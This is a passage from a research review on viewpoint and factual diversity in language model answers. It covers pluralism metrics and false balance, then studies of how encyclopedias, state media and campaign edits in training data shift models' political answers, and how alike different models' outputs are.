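Newer work uses other sources of opinion. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), Mundada, Surana and colleagues collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions, divided the comments into single opinions, and tested how many of them a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer of the opinions when the user had revealed a belief. One reviewer objected that the method mostly ignores how common each opinion is, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. *Large Language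 Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the same kind of score to statements meant to unite factions of lawmakers, and warns that longer texts could score higher because they have room for more positions. Comparisons between models should therefore limit answer length.

### Whose range of views?

Each of these measures depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. For factual diversity, Wright and colleagues used the top 40 Google results for each topic. Web search is a sensible standard if the worry is that people will ask a chatbot instead of searching. But the 40 pages have many authors, some of whom are wrong, and few people read 40 pages on a topic. The standard will also get weaker as language models write more of the web.

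Public and expert opinion can set very different standards. In the earlier example, voters were evenly divided over a chemical that 90% of published research found safe. A model that gave the two views in a ratio of nine to one would have the right range by the researchers' standard, but its 1.4 effective views would be too few by the public's standard of 2.0.

Toxicologists have no special authority over how much risk a town should accept in return for jobs, so public opinion is the more natural standard for that question.

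The most inclusive standard is to count every view that has some support. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which introduced the idea of Overton pluralism for language models, calls an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A widely held belief that the evidence contradicts meets only the second condition. The paper warns that a badly chosen range of views could lead models into false balance, where they present a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. It cites Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), who found that about half of the articles on global warming in four leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists largely agreed on the human role.

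Giving views space in proportion to their support, as Wikipedia's neutrality rule does, avoids false balance but can leave out a small minority's view entirely. An answer can reduce this conflict by mentioning a view without endorsing it, for example by describing a fringe theory in one sentence and adding that almost no evidence supports it. The OvertonScore would probably give such an answer no credit for the theory, because the theory's believers would not feel represented. A model trained to maximise the score might therefore learn to leave out the criticism.

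### Arguments for keeping rare views

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, since nobody is infallible. Or it may be only partly true but contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs.

Mill's reasons for opposing the suppression of opinions concern what people lose by not hearing them, whether the cause is a censor or a training set. They therefore apply to a language model's omissions, even though an omission isn't suppression, since the reader can look elsewhere. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them, not just in summaries by their own teachers. A consolidated source can't offer that, even if it mentions every view. An encyclopedia's paragraph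 on a minority theory normally describes the theory for outsiders, and a model that had learned only from such paragraphs might be able to name the theory but not argue for it.

Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, and saw that growth as a measure of human well-being. He also saw drawbacks in it, and wanted teachers to offset them by finding some way to confront students with the difficulties of a question, as an opponent would.

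In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman uses a computer model to argue that temporary disagreement can help a scientific community reach the right answer. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, shares the result with some of the others, and updates their beliefs based on the results they see. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky early run can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and no one then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some keep using the unpopular method for longer, so the community takes more time to agree but is more likely to agree on the right answer.

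Zollman uses the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium does cause most ulcers. A model trained on the medical literature of 1970 would have given the bacterial theory almost no weight. This would have reflected expert opinion accurately, but it would also have helped to keep researchers away from the theory.

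This is a good argument for diversity among people who produce evidence, but a much weaker one for everyone else, because a patient who picks an unpopular treatment at home adds very little to medical knowledge. Even among scientists, diversity doesn't always help. Zollman found that communities did badly when scientists both saw few results and started with very stubborn beliefs, because they took too long to agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when the two methods differ very little or each scientist collects little data.

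### When agreement is weak evidence

Diversity also matters because people use agreement as a sign of truth. Suppose each of five sources gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all five independently reach the same answer, the odds that it is right are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four copied the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

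If a user asks five language models the same question and all five learned the answer from one encyclopedia article, their agreement is little better evidence than the article alone. Even if the answer is correct, the user has lost a way of detecting errors. This doesn't mean that models should disagree more. Five models that agree because they learned from the same hundred careful studies aren't independent either, but their answer rests on good evidence. The user needs to know how many independent investigations the answer rests on, and can't learn this from any of the diversity measures above.

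### Accuracy or loss?

When answers can be checked, researchers can separate the removal of mistakes from a loss of variety among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and measured diversity among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the diversity that post-training removed was also missing among correct answers. In one programming test, only 38% was, so most of the variety lost there was in wrong answers. Disputed questions have no answer key, so researchers have to judge what the evidence can settle.

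Whether vaccines cause autism is a settled question. Large studies in several countries have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that started the scare. *Diagnosing our datasets* estimated that 31% of the relevant documents in Dolma nevertheless supported a link. If the rest denied it, the documents would contain 1.9 effective views. A model that supported the link in one answer out of 100 and denied it in the others would express 1.06 effective views. It would be more accurate than the documents, with almost half of their measured diversity gone.

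Narrowing could still do harm here if it removed facts along with the false view. A worried parent gains little from a bare "no" and more from an answer that explains where the claim came from, why the journal retracted the paper, and what the later studies compared. The model should therefore have low viewpoint diversity and high factual diversity on this question, and a study that reported only one of the two could easily mislead readers.

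Gun control is different because people disagree about how to weigh safety against liberty, which no study can settle. In the survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 61% of people held the most common view and about 5% held the mixed one. If the other four views were equally common, the effective number of views was about 3.6. A model that always argued for stricter laws, or always for gun rights, would reduce this to one. That would be a loss even in the first case, where most respondents agreed with the model.

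The gun debate also includes questions that evidence can answer, such as whether waiting periods reduce suicides. A single diversity score for the whole subject would fall if a model stopped repeating a mistaken figure about suicides, even though its answers on gun control would be better. The score would also fall if the model stopped explaining why some people value gun ownership as a protection against the state, which would make its answers worse.

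## Does changing the sources change what a model says?

Researchers have tested how reference sources influence models by training them on different encyclopedias and comparing the results, but they have not pretrained a large language model from scratch to do this. There is more evidence about news and the political balance of whole training corpora, but it applies only indirectly to encyclopedias.

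### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Baidu Baike, unlike Chinese Wikipedia, has to comply with Chinese censorship law. In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared the two encyclopedias using word embeddings (cited in Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). This older technique gives each word a single list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near it. If an encyclopedia often uses "protest" near "illegal" and "chaos", the list for "protest" ends up close to the lists for negative words.

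Yang and Roberts trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia and measured how close political words were to various adjectives. The two sets had very different associations for democracy, freedom, equality and collective action, and for people and events in Chinese history. The researchers then used the embeddings in programs that rate the sentiment of news headlines. The programs learned from the same labelled headlines, but their ratings depended partly on which encyclopedia the embeddings came from.

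This is clear evidence that the choice of encyclopedia can matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopedias also have different authors, since China blocks Wikipedia and many of Wikipedia's Chinese-language editors live outside China. Each set of embeddings was trained on one encyclopedia alone, whereas Wikipedia supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training text. An association between "democracy" and negative adjectives is also a slant, which is different from a narrow range of views.

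### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a similar comparison with modern language models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which means they continued the models' training on a smaller set of text. They trained one copy of each model on Wikipedia's versions of 52,304 political articles and another on Grokipedia's versions of the same articles.

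The two encyclopedias describe some politicians differently. Wikipedia neutrally states that Ohio's governor signed a bill banning most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, while Grokipedia begins its sentence about the same event with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 politicians in November 2026. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats did not differ from Wikipedia's in political position.

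After fine-tuning, the researchers tested how a user's political orientation affected whether the model adopted the user's position in a debate. The effect differed significantly between the models trained on Wikipedia and those trained on Grokipedia, at both model sizes. This is probably the closest existing test of one reference source against another, because the articles covered the same subjects. But it measured how models respond to users' arguments, and a model can become more receptive to conservatives without presenting more or fewer positions of its own. The encyclopedia was also the last thing each model trained on, which probably gave it more influence than it would have had as a small part of pretraining.

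### Edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. The group has recorded 125 edits to 115 articles. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) argue that these edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. Their evidence comes mainly from data attribution, which estimates which training documents caused a model's output.

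The simplest form of attribution would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes. That takes a full training run for every document, so researchers use gradients instead. A model's loss on a text is a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and it gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. If L(d) is the loss on a document d and L(q) is the loss on a question q, one training step on the document changes the loss on the question by about

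ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(d) · ∇L(q),

where η is the size of the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the document makes the model better at predicting the question.

Brazilek and colleagues first used TrackStar, which ranks documents by how similar their gradients are to the question's. They collected 36 pairs of passages, each pair from a single Wikipedia article, with one passage about animal welfare and the other about something else, such as a company's history or store locations. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 passages for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. Welfare passages made up 68% of the top five passages for the welfare questions and 52% for the other questions. Chance would give 50% for both.

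This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about cage-free eggs is more relevant to a supermarket's welfare policy than one about its store locations, regardless of who wrote them. TrackStar would rank the passages this way even if Llama had never trained on them, because it compares gradients in the finished model and does not use a record of its training data.

Their second method, MAGIC, does follow the training. It fine-tunes a model, records its state at every step, and works backwards through those steps to estimate how the loss on each question would have changed without each document. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from the campaign's edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles, using five different document orders. All ten of the most influential documents for the welfare questions were campaign edits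 every time, compared with between four and six for the other questions.

MAGIC also gave some indication of which edits matter most. The edits that consistently ranked near the top contained specific, dated facts, such as a restaurant chain's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint that progress was slow. Short statements of a politician's position and ratings from campaigners' scorecards did not consistently rank that high.

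Finally, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the control passages, and compared the two copies' perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a lower value means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
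|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the controls | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline improvement of 32% compares 8.4 with 12.4. The improvement over the original model is 29%, and training on the control passages produced a similar gain (26%) on control text. The abstract calls the welfare text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the method description mentions only the two sets of passages used for training. If the model was tested on those passages, it may have memorised some of their wording.

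The three tests don't establish that the campaign's editing matters, because the control passages were about other subjects and any text about animal welfare might have produced the same results. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they measured how well models predict text rather than what a chatbot says. They disclose that all of them are affiliated with animal welfare research organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the campaign.

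Dilution is an even larger problem. The edits made up half of the 236 documents in the fine-tuning experiment, but if each of the 125 edits were 300 tokens long, they would make up only about one token in 160 million of Olmo 3's training text. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect in leading commercial models would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. They base this estimate on the relative sizes of pretraining corpora and the assumption that developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But they measured the effect during fine-tuning on 236 documents, so the comparison shouldn't start from the size of the small model's pretraining corpus.

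They also argue that news articles and campaigners' press releases repeat the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. That repetition makes a model more likely to report a broken promise on caged hens, but the Wikipedia edit is then less likely to be the reason. If the edits had any effect, they probably broadened what models say by adding facts that other accounts of a company leave out.

### Adding state media to a model's training

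The best evidence that changing a model's training text changes its political answers comes from research on news. China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts, which they publish as articles. Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 of these articles and another 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then ran six studies, starting with what training data contains and ending with how commercial models answer.

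The first study searched CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web pages, for long sequences of words shared with the state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

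Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents came from Wikipedia's own site, so state media documents were about 41 times as common. When the researchers matched documents by text instead of web address, using a similar quantity of Wikipedia articles, that ratio fell to 12. This suggests that roughly 0.14% of the documents contain substantial Wikipedia text, most of them copies on other sites.

The second study tested whether commercial models had trained on this material. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

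In the third study, the most important one here, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on state-scripted news and another on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the first set by topic, year and length. They trained a third on random Chinese web pages with the state-coordinated material removed. They then gave every version the same English post-training, asked it 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

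After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country, and the version trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

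Because this is an experiment, it supports a causal claim about this model. It probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model saw only those articles at the end of its training, and models tend to remember later text better. Waight and colleagues say that training large models from scratch on different mixes would be ideal but prohibitively expensive. They describe their experiment as an imperfect approximation that demonstrates a plausible mechanism.

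The remaining studies looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the share was 53%, about what chance would give. When an AI judge compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models, the share for questions about China ranged from 69% to 88%. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

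The last study covered 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction.

These differences between languages could have other causes, such as more patriotic writing by ordinary people or differences in post-training. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six together. On a companion website, they repeated three of the studies with newer models. All the newer models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and they completed state media phrases much more often than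 the older models had.

### What carries over to encyclopedias

The experiment with Llama measured which way the answers moved but didn't measure how many positions they covered. Suppose a model calls China an autocracy in 90% of its answers and a democracy in 10%. If training on state media changes the split to 50–50, the answers become more favourable to the government, and the effective number of views rises from 1.4 to 2.0. If the split changes to 10–90, the answers become even more favourable, but the effective number of views returns to 1.4. A slanted source can therefore widen a model's range if its earlier training data contained little of that slant.

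Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, the wording is consistent, and few other texts exist in the language. English Wikipedia meets these conditions poorly because, although copies of an article repeat its wording, there is an enormous amount of other English text on any major subject. An encyclopedia in a language with little web text could meet all three. The researchers also ran a small study of government vaccination schedules and found signs that institutions other than state media can influence models' answers. A vaccination schedule resembles an encyclopedia entry more than a news article does, because it states one agreed version of the facts.

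The amount of competing text varies greatly between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from the web corpora FineWeb and FineWeb2. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of Norwegian's two written forms. The Norwegian state media pages all came from editorially independent outlets, so a large state media share doesn't always mean government control.

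For Chinese, the share was 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. This is probably mostly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text anywhere. About 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites, so the comparable figure in their corpus would also be about 0.2%.

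In English, state media's share of all pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, outlets under editorial control went from 39% to 93% of the state media pages. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since 2024 to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. They applied 2025 ratings of the outlets to every year, but using 2022 ratings gave a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The views in a corpus can thus change when some publishers withdraw, even if the others write the same things as before. An encyclopedia that remains free to copy could become a larger share of the remaining text, though nobody appears to have measured this.

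### The political balance of whole corpora

If Wikipedia's slant were a main cause of models' political leanings, corpora with less Wikipedia should be less slanted. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three model families, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last column below gives the Hill-Shannon diversity (maximum 2) of the left-leaning and right-leaning documents only.

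| Corpus | Wikipedia's own pages | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Included | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| RefinedWeb | Removed | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| Dolma 3, pretraining | 0.04% of text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 1.92 |

The lowest ratio in the study was 1.66, in Olmo 3's midtraining text. The highest was 6.28, in the example answers from Olmo 3's post-training, where the effective number of sides was 1.5. The pretraining corpora are therefore skewed, but by this simple measure their effective number of sides is still almost two.

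In a test on news articles, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true skew could be larger. It also wrongly labeled 14% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Most web pages aren't political and should be easier to label, but there are so many that even a low error rate could noticeably affect the totals. As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from news outlets with known political leanings and found a skew in the same direction in RefinedWeb and both Olmo 3 corpora.

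Left-leaning documents were more often about racial minorities, renewable energy or affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity or gun laws. Some of the skew may therefore reflect which subjects people write about most, rather than which side's views are more common when both discuss the same question.

### A skew without Wikipedia

According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org. It still has 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so a corpus can be clearly skewed without Wikipedia's own pages. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites could contribute to the skew, but they are unlikely to make up much of the corpus.

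Dolma 3 supports the same conclusion. Even if every Wikipedia article leaned left, removing them all would lower the ratio only from 1.77 to about 1.75, assuming Wikipedia's share of the documents is close to its share of the text. But the corpora differ in many other ways, so their ranking in the table doesn't show what adding Wikipedia to any one of them would do.

RefinedWeb is a better test than Falcon2-11B, the open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi that Ceron and colleagues paired with it. The English part of RefinedWeb made up only 69% of the model's text in the first and longest stage of training, according to *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* by Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024). The rest was web text in other languages, code, books, scientific articles, patents and online conversations. A general description of the data also mentions encyclopedias,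 although the detailed list of sources doesn't. The final stage used a proprietary mixture. Falcon2 may well have trained on Wikipedia, so its answers can't show how a model trained without an encyclopedia would answer.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the corpora with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they calculated a corpus's stance as

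(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O is the number opposing it. If 300 documents support expanding welfare and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances on a similar scale, they used 239 statements from European voting guides and asked about each one 2,160 times, in different wordings.

The average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only eight points. For Falcon2 and its training data, RefinedWeb, the correlation was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

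A high correlation also doesn't show that a model got its opinions from its own corpus, because the corpora were so alike. The four pretraining and midtraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model has a correlation of 0.92 with its own corpus, as the Olmo 3 base model did, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with a second one, the model's correlation with the second is at least

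0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.77.

The model would appear to reflect a corpus it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal". The results are consistent with models learning the general balance of opinion on the English-language web, which would make any one encyclopedia a minor influence on these broad issues. The results don't show what happens on obscure subjects.

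### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have pretrained the same model with and without reference sources and compared the range of views in its answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, claims that when AI developers try to omit Wikipedia, the resulting answers are "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable" (quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*). If so, reference sources would widen the range of views models express rather than narrow it. That may be right, but establishing it would take a comparison of models trained with and without those sources.

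*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) comes closest to testing this. It filtered documents out of two corpora, one of them The Pile, pretrained models on what remained, and tested them on various tasks, but it did not measure the range of views they expressed. RefinedWeb's developers released models with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters, trained on that corpus alone, and tested them on standard benchmarks. Anyone could sample those models' answers to disputed questions, but there are no matching models trained with Wikipedia added to compare them with.

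A good experiment would need at least four versions of the training text. One would contain no reference sources, one would contain them once, and one would repeat them about six times. The fourth would replace them with the same amount of unconsolidated text about the same subjects, such as the books and articles that Wikipedia cites. Without the fourth, researchers could not tell whether an effect came from merging accounts into one or just from adding text about neglected subjects. They would also have to remove copies of Wikipedia from the web pages in the training text and avoid any quality filter that used Wikipedia as its example of good text.

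Researchers should then sample answers from the base models, count distinct claims separately from distinct positions, and repeat the test after giving every model the same post-training. The questions need to cover both well-documented and obscure disputes, with separate results for each, because the effects could be opposite.

Computing time is less of an obstacle for small models than for large ones. The first stage of Falcon2's training, on 4.5 trillion tokens, used 1,024 processors for 24 days. If computing time is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would need about a five-hundredth as much, or six days on eight of the same processors. But such a small model may be below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for learning rare facts, so researchers would need to repeat the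 experiment at several sizes to see whether the effect grows with model size.

The effect may also be hard to detect. Suppose a model's answers exactly match the shares in the example of the abandoned city. With fifty copies of the summary, researchers would need about 290 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the explanations missing from the encyclopedia had become rarer. They would need about 11,000 answers from each model with six copies, and 370,000 with one. They could pool answers to many questions to get that many. But two models trained on the same text in a different order also differ slightly, and with a single copy of the encyclopedia that random difference could easily be larger than the effect. Researchers would therefore need several training runs for each version of the training text.

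## Do different models give the same answers?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without encyclopedias in its training data, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. If reference sources narrow the views models express, models from different companies should give similar answers, because their developers have much the same reference works available. Similar answers alone wouldn't show that reference sources are the cause, because the companies have a lot else in common.

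### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind*, an October 2025 paper, compared how more than 70 models answered 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Its main text describes 25 of the models in detail. Researchers sampled 50 answers to each request from each model and measured their similarity with sentence embeddings. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers from the same model to the same request were also similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

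Some of the overlap was word for word. When the researchers asked for a description of a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Qwen, a model family from one company, wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

The researchers could not identify the cause, because the companies don't disclose how they train their models. They suggested that developers in different regions may use the same data sources, or that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote.

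### How much comes from the question?

Two answers to the same question are similar partly because they share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The least similar pairs of models in the original study scored about the same (0.71).

The original study treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. In the reanalysis, published in September 2026, 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed that threshold, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. But 61% of the original study's same-prompt pairs passed it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That rate is about two to three times as high, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

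A rough calculation can estimate how many pairs of answers share an idea. Suppose every pair with the same idea passes the threshold, and 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also pass. For 61% of all pairs to pass, between 43% and 52% would have to share an idea, or more if some same-idea pairs fall short. However, the 61% comes from pairs of answers by one model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with each other.

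The clearest agreement between models is in their metaphors for time. "River" appeared in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models and in 80.5% of those that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. The original study described two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, alongside many other rare comparisons. Of the 12 subjects in the reanalysis, time produced the least variety within each model.

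People might be just as uniform, since writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study had human answers for comparison. For other tasks, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who gave standard creativity tests to people and language models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for differences in the answers' structure.

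The original study found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. That count would be one if the models were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models still differ recognisably.

Rewording the request also changed the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five tended to raise diversity as measured by embeddings. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance, and the labelling model failed to classify far more of the reworded answers than of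 the originals.

*Artificial Hivemind* reports less success with the sampling method meant to increase variety, since 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7. It concludes that developers need more general solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and that the study tested no change to training. They add that a reanalysis of human ratings collected by the method's inventors shows no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling.

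This is weak evidence about the effect of encyclopedias, which contain few metaphors about time and no product advertisements. If reference works make models alike, the effect should be easier to find in statements of fact.

### What 27 models say about 155 topics

Wright and colleagues studied statements of fact by asking 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's models) about 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons or free speech, and the other 125 were people and events from 12 countries. The 1.7 million answers contained about 70 million claims, which they grouped by meaning to calculate an effective number of claims per topic.

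Diversity rose over the three years of model releases in every family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 had the largest gains over their predecessors. This contradicts the view that models are becoming steadily narrower, at least up to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. When the researchers scored the same answers by average embedding similarity, the method used in *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the improvement disappeared. Embedding similarity can miss changes in factual content and so make models look more static than they are.

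Even so, every model's answers were less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The effective number of claims averaged 3,110 for the search results, 18.7% more than GPT-5's 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the models' answers were a more complete sample of what the models could generate than the search results were of the web.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters had about 220 more effective claims per topic, and those with 27 billion or more had about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same statements. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, and the method doesn't check accuracy, so it counts a false claim as a new one. Some of the small models' apparent diversity could therefore come from errors.

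Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched when the question is asked, raised the average effective number from about 940 to 1,600. The gains were larger for general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for the other countries. Retrieval helped more when the search results on a country's topics were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which probably limited what they found about some other countries.

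These figures describe each model separately. Two models could each make 2,000 distinct claims about the Berlin Wall and share all of them or none. Pooling their claims would distinguish the two cases, because the effective number would stay at 2,000 in the first and double in the second.

### English Wikipedia and the local editions

The same study also compared models' claims directly with Wikipedia. For eight countries whose languages have very active editions, Wright and colleagues checked the claims against both the English article and the local-language article on each topic. They discarded claims that matched neither, then compared the diversity of claims matching the English article with that of claims matching the local one.

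The models represented the English article significantly better than the local one for five of the eight countries, and the local article significantly better for none. Topics from the United States, which the researchers used for comparison, had better coverage than topics from any of the eight countries.

This is the comparison between models' answers and the world that bears most directly on reference sources. The language editions contain different facts and national accounts, as the articles on Romanian history showed. If a model repeats the English edition's account of a Korean uprising and omits what the Korean edition adds, its users miss information that a reference work contains. The problem would then be dependence on one edition, which training on more encyclopedias could reduce.

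But a match doesn't show where a model learned a claim. English newspapers, books and travel sites repeat much of what English Wikipedia says, and some of them are its sources. A model trained on those alone could match the English article better than the Korean one, even if neither article was in its training data.

The design may also have favoured English. The researchers asked their questions in English, and a model might give more local information if asked in Korean. They chose only topics whose English article was rated at least "C", a middling grade on Wikipedia's scale, so the English articles were all reasonably developed, while the local ones could be short. A longer article contains more claims to match. Matching an English claim to a Korean sentence is probably also harder for software than matching it to an English one, so the study would miss some of the models' local knowledge.

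A stronger test would add a third text, such as English news coverage of the same event, trimmed to the length of the Wikipedia article. If models' claims matched the news as closely as they matched Wikipedia, the result would reflect English-language writing in general. A much closer match to Wikipedia would suggest that the encyclopedia was the source, though its many copies on other websites could account for some of the difference.

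### Eleven models and the same favourite papers

Models can also narrow what people read by choosing the same few sources from a longer list. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested this with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each of 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the researchers gave the model the real titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and let it cite at most ten. They invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

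If a model had no preferences, the 12 most-cited papers would receive 15.6% of its citations by chance. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times.

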